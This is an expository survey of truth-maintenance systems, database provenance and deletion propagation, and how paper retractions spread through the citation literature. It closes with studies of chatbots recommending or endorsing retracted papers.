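Provan gives a worst case based on *parity*, which is whether an odd number of n switches are on. The rules for computing it fit in 4n + 1 short clauses. But flipping any switch changes the answer, so a support set for "odd" must fix all n switches, and there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such sets. For 20 switches, 81 clauses produce 524,288 support sets. By contrast, checking whether a node has any support takes time proportional to the size of the problem.

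Provan also proves that listing all the support sets takes exponential time for almost all Boolean expressions, and concludes that the system requires too much computation to be a general-purpose tool. The proof is limited evidence against de Kleer's basic system, which accepts only rules of the form "if these statements hold, so does that one", a tiny fraction of all Boolean expressions. De Kleer considered the system practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because it is hard to construct a problem that forces it to examine every environment. However, the parity example uses rules of the permitted form, so the system is not guaranteed to be practical for every problem.

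Storing the labels makes lookup immediate once they are finished, but adding a single clause can still take exponential time in the worst case. Provan also shows that combining the labels into the smallest complete explanations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

One remedy is to trace support back only as far as intermediate conclusions, which the system in *CATMS* (DeCoste and Collins, 1991) can treat as assumptions. If the review's ten facts become assumptions, the label of its conclusion shrinks from 1,024 environments to one, which contains the ten facts. But when a user later asks what follows from a set of trials, the program first has to work out which facts those trials establish. DeCoste and Collins found that problem solvers commonly derive assumptions, partly because no one can know in advance what they will later assume. De Kleer had thought that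 deriving an assumption made little sense.

Other remedies depend on how the user poses the problem. De Kleer suggested generating solutions to the parity problem one at a time, but Provan objected that this still leaves the full labels in place.

Retraction often doesn't require complete labels. A system that has stored the justifications can wait until a journal withdraws a paper, then check which items still have support in time proportional to the size of the record. Provan credits Doyle-style systems with this speed when the record contains only simple rules. Complete labels are worth computing when someone wants to compare many possible retractions or know in advance which sources are essential to a conclusion.

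### Two hypotheses that failed

One branch of theoretical computer science has stated its assumptions openly for decades. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take time proportional to n² and n³ respectively. After many attempts produced only slight improvements, researchers adopted the hypotheses that no algorithm could lower either exponent.

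They used these hypotheses to argue that other problems are hard too. A *reduction* converts one problem into another. 3SUM reduces to finding three points on a line among n points, so a substantially faster algorithm for this geometric problem would also give one for 3SUM. If 3SUM needs about n² steps, so does the geometric problem.

The papers usually state the condition. In *Fredman's Trick Meets Dominance Product*, Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2023) introduce a group of lower bounds with the words "Under the hypothesis that APSP". In *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues (February 2026) still describe the 3SUM hypothesis as "central in fine-grained complexity", the field that studies these exponents.

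*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with algorithms that take time n^1.9992 and n^2.9995, respectively. Claude, an AI model developed by Anthropic, discovered the central algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended it. The savings are too small to be useful in practice, but the hypotheses had ruled out any reduction in the exponents.

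The refutation worked much like de Kleer's nogoods. Both 3SUM and APSP reduce to All-Edges Sparse Triangle, the task of deciding, for every connection in a sparse network, whether it belongs to a triangle. The label of "this problem is hard" was therefore {3SUM hypothesis}, {APSP hypothesis}. Because the claim had two separate supports, many researchers regarded the problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field. The new algorithm is fast on a lopsided version, in which one of three groups of points is much smaller than the other two. Each hypothesis alone implied that this version was hard. The conclusion would have survived the failure of one hypothesis, but the algorithm showed that the conclusion itself was false, which refuted both.

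The consequences differ from one statement to the next:

| Statement | What it rested on | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If 3SUM needs about n² steps, so does finding three points on a line | A proof | Still valid, but its condition is false |
| Finding three points on a line needs about n² steps | The 3SUM hypothesis | Unsupported, and an open question |
| APSP and the search for a triangle of negative total length either both have algorithms with an exponent below 3, or neither does | A proof | Still valid, and both now have one |
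| Finding such a triangle needs about n³ steps | The APSP hypothesis | False |

A reader who had treated the second statement as an established fact must now give it up. This doesn't mean that a faster method exists, because reductions from 3SUM to the geometric problem provide no algorithm for it, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams know of none that beats n². Vassilevska Williams and Williams proved the equivalence in the third row in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems*, without assuming that either problem is hard. Before October, the equivalence was a reason to think both were hard. Now the same proof can be used to turn an improvement on one into an improvement on the other.

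Some results need only a partial correction. Van den Brand, Nanongkai and Saranurak had based lower bounds on a family of conjectures about multiplying matrices with advance hints, with a separate case for each size of hint. The new algorithm refutes the cases with small hints. The family's best-known bounds rely on larger hints and are still supported. Researchers had also cited the conjectures to rule out any update time with an exponent below 2 for programs that estimate distances in a changing network and answer queries almost instantly. The surviving cases still rule out n^1.87, but not the range from about n^1.88 to n². Making this correction required knowing which case each proof used, which can't be learned from a citation to the conjectures as a whole.

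A weaker hypothesis could restore many of the lost bounds. Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggest assuming that the balanced version of All-Edges Sparse Triangle, with three groups of similar size, needs about m^(4/3) steps for m connections. Both refuted hypotheses implied this, but it doesn't imply either of them, and the October algorithm doesn't solve the balanced version faster. Lower bounds proved through the balanced problem would again depend on a hypothesis that nobody has refuted. As in CATMS, an intermediate conclusion becomes an assumption. But this assumption is less secure than it seemed when it followed from both hypotheses, because the long failure to find faster algorithms for 3SUM and APSP no longer supports it.

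Their other suggestion is to keep the old hypotheses only for "combinatorial" algorithms, an informal term for methods that avoid algebraic techniques such as fast matrix multiplication. Even these restricted hypotheses may soon be refuted. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, November 2026) solves 3SUM for whole numbers in less than quadratic time, using mainly subtraction and hashing. The paper leaves readers to decide whether the method is combinatorial. It also uses the same approach to refute the corresponding hypothesis for sums of any odd number of terms, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open.

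### What a truthful record requires

The 3SUM literature was unusually easy to repair because its theorems state their assumptions and anyone can check each step of the proofs. A truth-maintenance system needs its problem solver to supply both stated assumptions and checkable steps. De Kleer's four properties hold only relative to the justifications that the problem solver reports, so a correctly computed label can still be wrong.

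Suppose an assistant used all three trials to reach Z but logged only trial A. The label would be {A}, and retracting A would remove a claim that B and C still support. If the assistant wrongly logged that B alone was sufficient, retracting both A and C would leave Z in place. The system could not detect either mistake, because it never examines the statements themselves.

For the same reason, the system can't recognise that two sentences have the same meaning. De Kleer requires the problem solver to attach equivalent statements to the same node and warns that many of the system's advantages disappear otherwise. This is manageable for equations in a fixed notation, but an AI agent may store "the drug lowers mortality" in one note and "fewer patients died on the drug" in another. Unless the two notes are linked, a retraction that reaches one can miss the other.

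Developers who build agent memories on these ideas can make a model write down its claims and the reasons for them, although those reasons may not be how it reached the claims. Model weights contain no such list. To apply Doyle's or de Kleer's system to M1, someone would first have to establish which statements its weights encode and which training documents each statement depends on.

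## Provenance and deletion in databases

A database stores data in tables and produces new tables by running queries. Because a query is an exact instruction, software can work out which rows went into each result without a separate problem solver to report the reasons for it.

In *Materialized Views*, Gupta and Mumick define a *view* as a table that a query derives from stored tables. If the database saves the rows of a view, it doesn't have to run the query again whenever someone needs the answer. A chain of shops, for example, might save the total sales of each item in each shop, because adding up every receipt takes too long. When a clerk deletes a mistaken sale, the saved total is wrong until something updates it.

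*View maintenance* means updating a saved view to match changes in its sources. Recomputing the view from scratch always works, but one deleted row usually affects only a small part of it, so most methods are designed to compute just the change. If someone deletes an entire source table, starting from scratch may take less computation.

### Two ways to update a view

The book includes a 1993 paper by Gupta, Mumick and V. S. Subrahmanian that sets out two algorithms. Their example can be restated using flights. Suppose a table lists direct flights from London to Paris and Madrid, from Paris to Rome and Athens, and from Madrid to Rome. A view lists the trips that take exactly two flights. London–Rome has two derivations, one through Paris and one through Madrid, while London–Athens has only one, through Paris. The airline then cancels London–Paris.

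The *counting* algorithm stores the number of derivations beside each row of the view, here 2 for London–Rome and 1 for London–Athens. It handles the cancellation as follows:

1. It treats the cancelled flight as a first leg and pairs it with every second leg in the old table. This takes one derivation each from London–Rome and London–Athens.
2. It treats the cancelled flight as a second leg and pairs it with every first leg in the new table. No flight arrives in London, so nothing changes.
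3. It deletes the rows whose count has reached zero. London–Athens goes, and London–Rome stays with a count of 1.

Using the old table in one step and the new table in the other ensures that a trip that has lost both legs is subtracted only once. Keeping the counts takes almost no extra computation, because the database finds every derivation anyway when it first runs the query. The counts can also save work later, because a second view that depends only on whether London–Rome is possible doesn't need updating when the count falls from 2 to 1.

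*Delete and rederive*, or DRed, stores no counts. It first deletes every row derived from the cancelled flight, directly or through other rows, even if the row has another derivation. In this example it deletes both trips. It then restores any deleted rows that the surviving rows still produce, along with whatever follows from them. London–Rome returns because of the flights through Madrid. DRed over-retracts by design, much as Doyle's system sets labels to "unknown" before working them out again.

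### Rows that support each other

The two algorithms give different results when rules are circular. *Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations Revisited* (Motik, Nenov and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a single rule that reverses a relation. Suppose the rule is that if x is married to y, then y is married to x. A clerk enters "Ann is married to Ben". The rule produces "Ben is married to Ann", and from that it produces "Ann is married to Ben" again. The first statement has a count of 2, one for the clerk's entry and one for the rule, and the second has a count of 1.

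The clerk deletes the mistaken entry, and the first count falls from 2 to 1. The counting algorithm then stops because no row's count has reached zero. The database still lists Ann and Ben as married because each statement supports the other. Programming languages that free memory by counting references have the same problem with objects that refer to each other.

DRed deletes "Ann is married to Ben" and then "Ben is married to Ann", which depended on it. It then looks for other ways to derive them. It finds none, because the clerk's entry is gone and neither statement remains to derive the other from, so both stay deleted. If a second clerk had separately entered "Ben is married to Ann", DRed would restore that row and derive "Ann is married to Ben" from it.

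Keeping a separate count for each round of rule application fixes the counting method. The clerk's entry belongs to the first round, Ben's marriage to the second, and the repeated statement about Ann to the third. Removing the entry then removes the other two in turn. Motik and colleagues developed an efficient algorithm of this kind. They also improved DRed by making it look for another derivation of a fact before deleting the facts that depend on it. In their tests no method was best on every input, and all of them eventually become slower than recomputing from scratch as the number of changes grows.

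DRed can be slow because checking whether a row still follows is sometimes harder than deriving it. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2017) gives an example that applies to a list of co-authors. Suppose a professor has written n papers, each with a different student. Building the list takes time proportional to n. If someone then deletes all the students' names from the papers, DRed has to check whether another paper still connects each professor–student pair. A program that checks the conditions in a fixed order goes through all n papers for each of the n pairs, which takes n² steps. Hu, Motik and Horrocks instead count circular and non-circular derivations separately, which was usually faster, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

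A retraction may also take the form of a row added to a database. Suppose a view lists every trial not named in a retraction notice. Adding a notice for trial A removes A from the view, along with anything derived from A being there. Motik and colleagues therefore process additions and deletions together. Their rules do not let a row depend on its own absence, which avoids the endless relabelling that can occur in Doyle's system.

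### A polynomial for every row

A count gives the number of derivations but not the sources they used. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) instead attaches a polynomial to each row, and every source row has its own variable. When a query joins two rows, it multiplies their polynomials, because the result needs both rows. When it derives the same row in two ways, it adds the polynomials, because either derivation is enough. A *semiring* is any set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow the usual rules of arithmetic, except that subtraction and division may be impossible.

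With a, b and c standing for the three trials, the polynomial for claim Z is

Z = a + bc.

Retracting trial A means setting a to zero, which leaves Z = bc, so the claim still has support. Setting b to zero as well gives Z = 0 · c = 0, and the claim no longer has any support.

Claim Y, about safety for children, has the polynomial c. The recommendation needs both claims, so its polynomial is (a + bc) · c = ac + bc².

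| Item | Sources as a flat list | Polynomial | Without A | Without C | Without A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim Z | A, B, C | a + bc | bc | a | 0 |
| Claim Y | C | c | c | 0 | c |
| Recommendation | A, B, C | ac + bc² | bc² | 0 | 0 |

Claim Z and the recommendation have the same flat list of sources, but losing trial C invalidates only the recommendation. Green and colleagues show the same thing with two rows whose polynomials are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. Both rows come from r and s, but only the second survives if r is deleted.

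The exponent in bc² means that this derivation used trial C twice, once for each claim. The coefficient in 2r² means that there are two derivations from the same sources. Exponents and coefficients don't affect what survives a retraction. Dropping them, along with any product that contains a smaller product, leaves the support sets in de Kleer's labels.

The full polynomial is useful for other questions. Setting every variable to 1 gives Z = 2, the number the counting algorithm would store. The variables can also stand for events, with "or" in place of addition and "and" in place of multiplication. If each trial independently has a 90% chance of being sound, there is a 98.1% chance that Z has at least one intact support set. Green and colleagues prove that substituting values into the polynomial always gives the same answer as running the query on rows annotated with those values, so the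 database can keep one record and use it for all these purposes.

Circular rules can produce infinitely many derivations. If e is the clerk's entry, the polynomial for Ann's marriage is the infinite sum e + e + e + .... Green and colleagues therefore allow infinite sums and infinite coefficients, and take the smallest solution of the equations. When e is zero, that solution is zero for both statements, so the false marriage disappears. Their method covers queries that filter, join and merge tables, but not rules with "unless", which would need some form of subtraction.

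### Choosing what to delete

Sometimes a person starts from an unwanted result and has to decide which sources to remove. *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2002) discusses a database with two tables, one listing the groups each user belongs to and the other listing the files each group can read. A query combines them into a view of which user can read which file. Suppose Ann should not be able to read the payroll file but belongs to two groups that can. Deleting her row from the view doesn't help, because the row will come back the next time the query runs.

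For each group, the administrator has to remove either Ann's membership or the group's access to the file. Removing her membership may also block Ann from other files, and removing the group's access may lock out her colleagues. With two groups, there are four combinations of removals, and with 20 there are more than a million.

Buneman and colleagues measure a deletion by its *source side effects*, the source rows deleted, and its *view side effects*, the other results lost. For instance, removing claim Z requires deleting trial A and either B or C. Both choices delete two sources, but deleting C would also remove claim Y, so deleting B has fewer view side effects.

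The difficulty depends on which operations the query combines:

| The query may | Form of the polynomial | What to delete | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter rows, drop columns and merge tables | a + b + c | Every source | Easy, with only one solution |
| Filter rows and join tables | abc | Any one source | Easy, by comparing the side effects of each |
| Join tables and drop columns | ab + cd | At least one source from each product | NP-hard in general |
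| Join and merge tables | ab + cd | At least one source from each product | NP-hard in general |

Even for the query about Ann, deciding whether her access can be removed without any other change to the view is NP-hard. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a set of groups. Each of Ann's groups represents a statement, which is true if the administrator removes her membership and false if the group loses the file. A colleague who belongs to groups 1, 2 and 3 keeps the file only if at least one of those groups does, so at least one of the three statements must be true. Further users and files supply the puzzle's other conditions. A fast method for finding harmless deletions would therefore solve every puzzle of this type, and these puzzles are NP-complete.

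Finding the *fewest* source rows to delete is easy for Ann's query. When tables join in a chain, each derivation is a path through them, and fast methods can cut every path with the fewest deletions. Other joins can make this problem NP-hard too. Many everyday queries avoid this because they join tables on a unique key, as when each employee has only one department.

*Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?* (Makhija and Gatterbauer, 2024) handles all these problems with one integer linear program. The program assigns a 0 or 1 to each source row, derivation and result, with 1 meaning "deleted", and finds the consistent assignment that does the least damage. A user can also list results that must survive. The program runs in polynomial time on every case known to be easy, but for queries that use the same table more than once, researchers often don't know which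 cases are easy. Work on this question continues in *The Complexity of Resilience for Digraph Queries* (2026). *Resilience* is the smallest number of rows whose removal makes a yes-or-no query false, and for claim Z it is 2.

As with a contradiction in Doyle's system, the choice of which source to delete doesn't show which source is wrong. For claim Z, the calculation selects B for deletion instead of C only because claim Y depends on C, and that dependence isn't evidence against B.

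Correcting a value, such as a misprinted dose, requires a record of where the value was copied from. Buneman and colleagues call this *where-provenance* and distinguish it from *why-provenance*, the reasons a row is in the result. In their example, a note that one person's age is too low should be copied with that entry into every view that includes it, but should not be attached to other people of the same age. Two queries that always return the same rows can still pass on different notes, because they may copy the same value from different tables. A correction therefore depends on knowing which query ran.

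### The same answer every time

All these methods assume that running the same derivation twice on the same rows gives the same answer. Motik and colleagues require an update to leave exactly the rows that recomputing from scratch would produce, which makes sense only if recomputing always produces the same rows. DRed relies on the same assumption when it restores a row, as does setting a variable to zero instead of rerunning the query.

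Under this assumption, an item is live exactly when its polynomial is not zero. A live item may still be ungrounded, since a query that matches patients to the wrong trial will make the same mistake every time. Even a query breaks the assumption if it draws a random sample, as does a language model that writes a different summary each time it reads the same three trials.

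## How retractions travel through the scientific literature

A scientific paper lists its sources but has no query that shows how its conclusions follow from them. When a journal retracts a trial, software can quickly find the papers that cite it, but someone has to read them to learn which ones depend on it.

### From the journal to the reader

A journal announces a retraction in a *retraction notice*, a short statement that identifies the paper and should explain what is wrong with it. The paper normally stays online, labeled as retracted. Under the COPE and ICMJE guidelines, the notice and the paper should link to each other in every online version.

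Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions, collects retraction notices in a database. In 2023, Crossref, the non-profit that registers permanent identifiers for papers, acquired the database and made it free to download. It listed over 23,000 retracted publications in May 2020 (Fu and Schneider, *Towards Knowledge Maintenance in Scientific Digital Libraries with the Keystone Framework*). By 15 August 2024 it had 55,237 entries (Baas, 2025, *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*), although some of these are not retractions. Journals sometimes retract papers in large batches. *Bioengineered* retracted 119 in October 2026 alone, during an investigation into suspected *paper mills*, businesses that sell fake research papers (Retraction Watch, 2026, *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues*).

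In 2024, the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a US standards body, published a recommended practice called Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC). It covers how publishers and databases should share this information, and leaves the decision to retract to journals. The publisher should give the retraction notice its own identifier, add "RETRACTED" to the start of the paper's title, and send the updated information to the services that list the paper.

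Zotero, a program for storing papers and formatting references, compares its users' libraries with the Retraction Watch database of retracted papers and warns them of matches. A publisher can run the same check on the reference list of a new manuscript.

### Where notices get lost

A PDF saved before the retraction carries no retraction label, and a preprint or a copy in a university archive may not have one either. In a sample of 120 retracted papers, *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found a clear label on about 82% of the official versions, but warns that other copies may lack one. About 56% of the retractions came with little or no explanation, so someone who relied on one part of a paper may not be able to tell whether that part was at fault.

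Retraction labels also differ between services. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) describes a check of 150 retracted papers. Publishers had labelled 88% of the PDFs. PubMed, the main public index of medical papers, marked all 150 as retracted, while CINAHL, a nursing database, marked none. A nurse using CINAHL could therefore miss a retraction that a doctor would see in PubMed.

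Many notices also arrive late. Half of the 7,766 retractions that Hsiao and Schneider could date came within about two years of publication, but in 2020 one journal retracted a paper from 1975. By the time a notice appears, researchers who cited the paper may have finished their work and have no reason to look at their references again.

### Citations after a retraction

In *Retracted, but still cited*, Thornhill (2026) matched the Retraction Watch database with OpenCitations, an open index of citations between papers, and found 979,533 citations to 46,425 retracted papers. Of the citations with a usable date, 33.4% came after the retraction, and half of those came more than 614 days after it. Some of the citations made soon after a retraction are excusable, since Hsiao and Schneider note that medical journals take a median of 224 days to publish a submitted manuscript.

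To allow for this delay, Hsiao and Schneider counted only citations made after the calendar year of the retraction. In the open-access medical literature, they found 13,252 sentences and table entries that cited a retracted paper. To see whether the citing authors mentioned the retraction, they searched these and the neighbouring sentences for words such as "retracted" and "withdrawn", looked for references to the retraction notice, and checked the matches by hand. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. The search could miss unusual wording, but probably not often enough to change the overall result. Authors also cited the papers in much the same parts of their articles before and after retraction, mostly in introductions and discussions.

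Publicity seems to help news of a retraction reach the people who cite the paper. A 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield and others falsely linked a childhood vaccine to autism, and the journal retracted it in full in 2010 after years of news coverage. Of the works that cited it from 2011 to 2018, 71.7% mentioned the retraction.

It is less clear how far a retraction reduces citations. One study in Hsiao and Schneider's review compared equal periods before and after retraction for 250 papers and found fewer citations afterwards for 240 of them, but papers tend to attract fewer citations as they age anyway. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a comparison that accounts for age. Among one researcher's clinical trials, those with a retraction or other warning followed the same rise and fall in citations as those without. The investigators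 believe this holds more widely because the trials appeared in 65 journals, but Orrall, in *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers*, reports that Jodi Schneider, the co-author of the two studies above, is less convinced. Some papers are even cited more after retraction than before, including about 30% of the 887 in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*.

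### One falsified trial

In 2005 the journal *Chest* published a trial in which omega-3 fats appeared to reduce inflammation in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The journal retracted the paper in October 2008 because the authors' university had found that one of them, Wataru Matsuyama, had falsified data.

The trial's citations in one major index rose from seven in the two years before its retraction to 14 in the two years after. Researchers who followed its citations until the end of 2019 were able to read 112 works that cited it after the retraction. Five mentioned the retraction, and three of those were by members of that team. Even in 2020, a reader could easily miss the retraction notice. A search for the trial's title on ScienceDirect, the publisher's site, returned the trial first and the notice 82nd. The notice's heading didn't include the title.

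The researchers also examined indirect citations. Of the works that didn't mention the retraction, 44 described the trial's methods or results. The researchers read 152 works that cited the 35 most recent of these, and in 23 they found statements that seemed to come at least partly from the falsified trial. Eighteen of the 23 cited the same 2012 review article. None of the 23 cited the trial itself, so a list of works citing the trial would not include them.

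Unlike claim Z, the omega-3 claim had no other trials to support it, since nobody had published another with the same aims by 2019. Researchers may have put off running one because they thought the question had been answered.

### Meta-analyses and guidelines

It is usually hard to tell whether a paper would have reached the same conclusion without one of its sources. A *meta-analysis* is an exception. It combines the results of several trials into one estimate, generally giving more weight to the more precise trials. Anyone with the data can leave out a trial and recalculate the estimate. Meta-analyses are usually part of a *systematic review*, which tries to find every study on a question.

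In the VITALITY study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) recalculated meta-analyses on a large scale to exclude retracted trials. They searched the papers that cited 1,330 retracted trials and found 4,095 meta-analyses that used the trials' data, in 847 systematic reviews. They first repeated each original calculation and reproduced 3,902 results, then recalculated those without the retracted trials.

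| After removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| At least one of these happened | 20.6% |
| Both happened | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

The percentages account for the possibility that one trial or review contributed many meta-analyses. About four in five results kept both their direction and their significance. Discarding every meta-analysis that included a retracted trial would therefore be over-retraction in most cases, although the published estimates would still need correcting. Smaller meta-analyses were more likely to change direction, with odds 2.6 times as high for those with ten trials as for those with 20 or more. Journals had retracted every trial in 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, leaving no evidence.

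A result can lose significance just because fewer patients remain in the calculation, so a change in significance is weaker evidence of harm than a change in direction. Xu and colleagues also removed retracted trials regardless of why they were retracted. About 29% of these trials had no recorded problem with their data, so some of the recalculations may have left out sound evidence.

*The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* summarises smaller studies, which had produced mixed results. Removing retracted work made no significant difference in one sample of 229 meta-analyses, but altered more than half of the 22 meta-analyses in another. Differences in the number of trials per meta-analysis could well produce this kind of discrepancy.

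Xu and colleagues then examined clinical guidelines. They identified 218 meta-analyses, in 68 reviews, whose implied conclusion had changed substantially, and found 157 guideline documents that drew on those reviews. These guidelines did not necessarily give bad advice, because a guideline can cite a review without using the affected result. One of the reviews, from 2006, compared two drugs for nausea after surgery, droperidol and granisetron. With all 19 trials, the drugs differed significantly, with a risk ratio of 1.36, where 1 would mean no difference. Without the 16 retracted trials, the ratio was 0.94 and the difference was no longer significant. A 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery cited the review but didn't use this result. The same guideline described the safety of anti-nausea drugs as well established, partly on the basis of meta-analyses. The review's comparison of dizziness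 with droperidol and with a placebo came from eight trials, all now retracted. Their retraction could matter, although the guideline's statement covered far more evidence.

The figure of 157 may also be too low, because the search covered only guidelines in English and left out those that used a retracted trial directly.

Of the 847 reviews, 38.3% came out after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials, so checking the references before publication would have caught many of these cases. The rest needed correcting after publication, but *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. Corrections are slow even on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) found 1,181 citations of retracted papers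 on the English site. Of these, 71.6% needed a repair or a warning, and these citations stayed up for a median of 3.68 years.

### What a citation reveals

Researchers sometimes cite a paper to disagree with it. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* (Suelzer, Deal and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,153 works that cited the paper behind the vaccine scare and found that most of the citations were negative. A program that treated every citation as support would count much of the research debunking the scare as dependent on that paper.

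A cited article may also give no support to the statement it is cited for. *MyCites* describes an analysis of 306 citations in ecology in which this was true of 7.2% of the cited articles. Retracting such an article does not weaken the case for the statement.

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through the medical literature. The belief was that patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures them. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them.

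Four papers with data supporting the claim, all from one laboratory, received 94% of the 214 citations to the original measurements, while six papers with data that weakened or contradicted it received 6%. Reviews and other papers without relevant data of their own spread the claim further. By 2007 there were 220,553 chains of supporting citations, and 95% of them passed through four reviews by the same research group.

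Some authors misreported the findings they cited. One study found no β-amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Others cited a hypothesis as fact. An early paper suggested that the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later one cited it to support the statement that the protein does appear early.

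Greenberg classified the citations himself, and a colleague checked 17% of the papers, so another reader might have judged some citations differently. But *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern among papers on removing lung tumours that have spread from the bowel.

The number of citation chains is misleading for anyone tracing a retraction. A program that followed them could count many independent supports for the β-amyloid claim, even though the most cited evidence came from four papers, two of which probably reported mostly the same data. Citation alerts would not have helped, because the problem was how other authors used these papers, which a retraction notice doesn't address.

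### Keystone citations

Fu and Schneider propose checking, for each citation, whether the paper's argument would fail without it. They define a *keystone statement* as one "whose unreliability threatens the argument for a main finding". A *keystone citation* supports such a statement.

They tested the idea on a programming error. Chemists often identify a molecule by calculating the magnetic signals each candidate structure should produce and comparing them with measurements. In 2019, researchers discovered that a widely used set of scripts for this could give different answers on different operating systems, because the systems sorted files in different orders. According to one headline, more than 100 published studies might contain errors. Fu, a chemist by training, read ten papers the researchers had listed as affected.

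| What the paper took from the published method | Papers | Could the error affect its findings? |
|---|---|---|
| A way of fitting calculated signals to measured ones | 3 | No |
| An earlier step, before the faulty script | 2 | No |
| An example of past success, for the introduction | 1 | No |
| The calculated signals themselves | 4 | Yes |

Even the last four papers might be correct, because their authors hadn't reported which operating system they used, and only they could settle that. Narrowing the list from ten papers to four had required a reader who understood the chemistry.

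The framework also records whether a statement cites one paper or several. Losing the only source is usually worse than losing one of three, unless the argument depends on all three. Fu and Schneider treat a systematic review's conclusion as depending on all its studies together, so it should be rechecked if any one of them is retracted. COPE similarly advises that such reviews may need correction or retraction. The VITALITY results suggest that most conclusions would still hold after rechecking.

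In a second test, Fu and Schneider examined an influential study of Alzheimer's disease in mice. The study relied on a protein called PSD-95 as a marker of damage to connections between brain cells, and cited a 2006 paper for this choice. But that paper only summarised other research on PSD-95 in its introduction, and its own experiment didn't involve the protein. Fu and Schneider call this *pass-through support*. Retracting the 2006 paper because of its experiment wouldn't affect the choice of marker. A retraction of the earlier research could undermine the mouse study, but its authors would receive no alert if they had cited only the 2006 paper.

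Authors also sometimes leave out citations. Of 115 review articles that repeated a questionable claim about iron in Alzheimer's disease, eight cited nothing for it. A search for keystone citations can't find uncited dependence like this.

### Whom to alert

The simplest policy is to alert everyone who has cited a retracted paper. Software can do this as soon as the notice appears, without anyone judging which papers depend on the retracted one. Citing authors know their own arguments and can judge whether they need correcting, and even those with nothing to correct learn not to cite the paper again. Few later citations mention the retraction, so many authors probably haven't heard about it.

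But most of these alerts would concern citations that the citing paper's conclusions don't depend on. The 1,330 trials in the VITALITY study had been cited 82,398 times. Their data had been used in meta-analyses in 847 reviews, 68 of which contained a result that changed substantially. Other papers will have relied on the trials in other ways, but probably only a minority. Authors who receive many irrelevant alerts may start to ignore them.

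Fu and Schneider suggest selective alerts. An expert would write a set of questions covering the ways a paper could have used the faulty finding. Several non-experts would then apply the questions to each citing paper, and editors could press the few affected authors for an answer. The risk is that a screener misses a paper that depends on the finding, so its authors are not alerted.

The two policies can work together. An uncorrected meta-analysis can influence treatment for years, so it makes sense to automatically notify everyone who cited a retracted paper, even if some of them lose a minute to an unnecessary email, and to require a reply only where the citing paper's conclusions seem to depend on the retracted work. Systematic reviews are a good place to start because software can usually recognise them by their titles, and their tables show which trials they combined.

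Neither policy would have reached the 23 works that seem to have repeated the omega-3 result at second hand. These works cited the 2012 review and other papers instead, so the alert would have had to continue through those papers, with someone checking at each step what the next paper had used. An alert would also miss people who read a retracted paper and acted on it without citing it. *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026) points out that chatbots that recommend retracted papers increase the number of such readers.

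## What language models do with retracted papers

Publishers' websites normally label retracted papers, but someone who asks a chatbot about the same topic sees only its answer, so the answer has to include the warning. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal described asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper retracted in 2017 and described it as peer-reviewed. For a question about the immune system, it offered as the "one authoritative citation" a 2015 paper retracted in 2024 for falsified data. Two hand-picked examples can't show how often this happens, and nearly all the larger tests used older models.

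### Tests of what models have learned

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 217 papers in September 2024. Journals had retracted most of the papers, and critics or editors had raised concerns about the rest. All had attracted a lot of attention online, so the model was more likely to have learned about their problems. The researchers gave it each paper's title and abstract and asked it 30 times to grade the paper on the four-star scale that British universities use for research quality. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers averaged between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

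The researchers also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers fully or partly endorsed the claim, and about 1% called it false. Some of these claims may be true on other evidence, so an endorsement wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the model endorsed a claim about the earliest known species of cheetah, which rested on a single forged fossil and a paper retracted in 2012. It consistently expressed doubt about only five claims, three of them about COVID-19.

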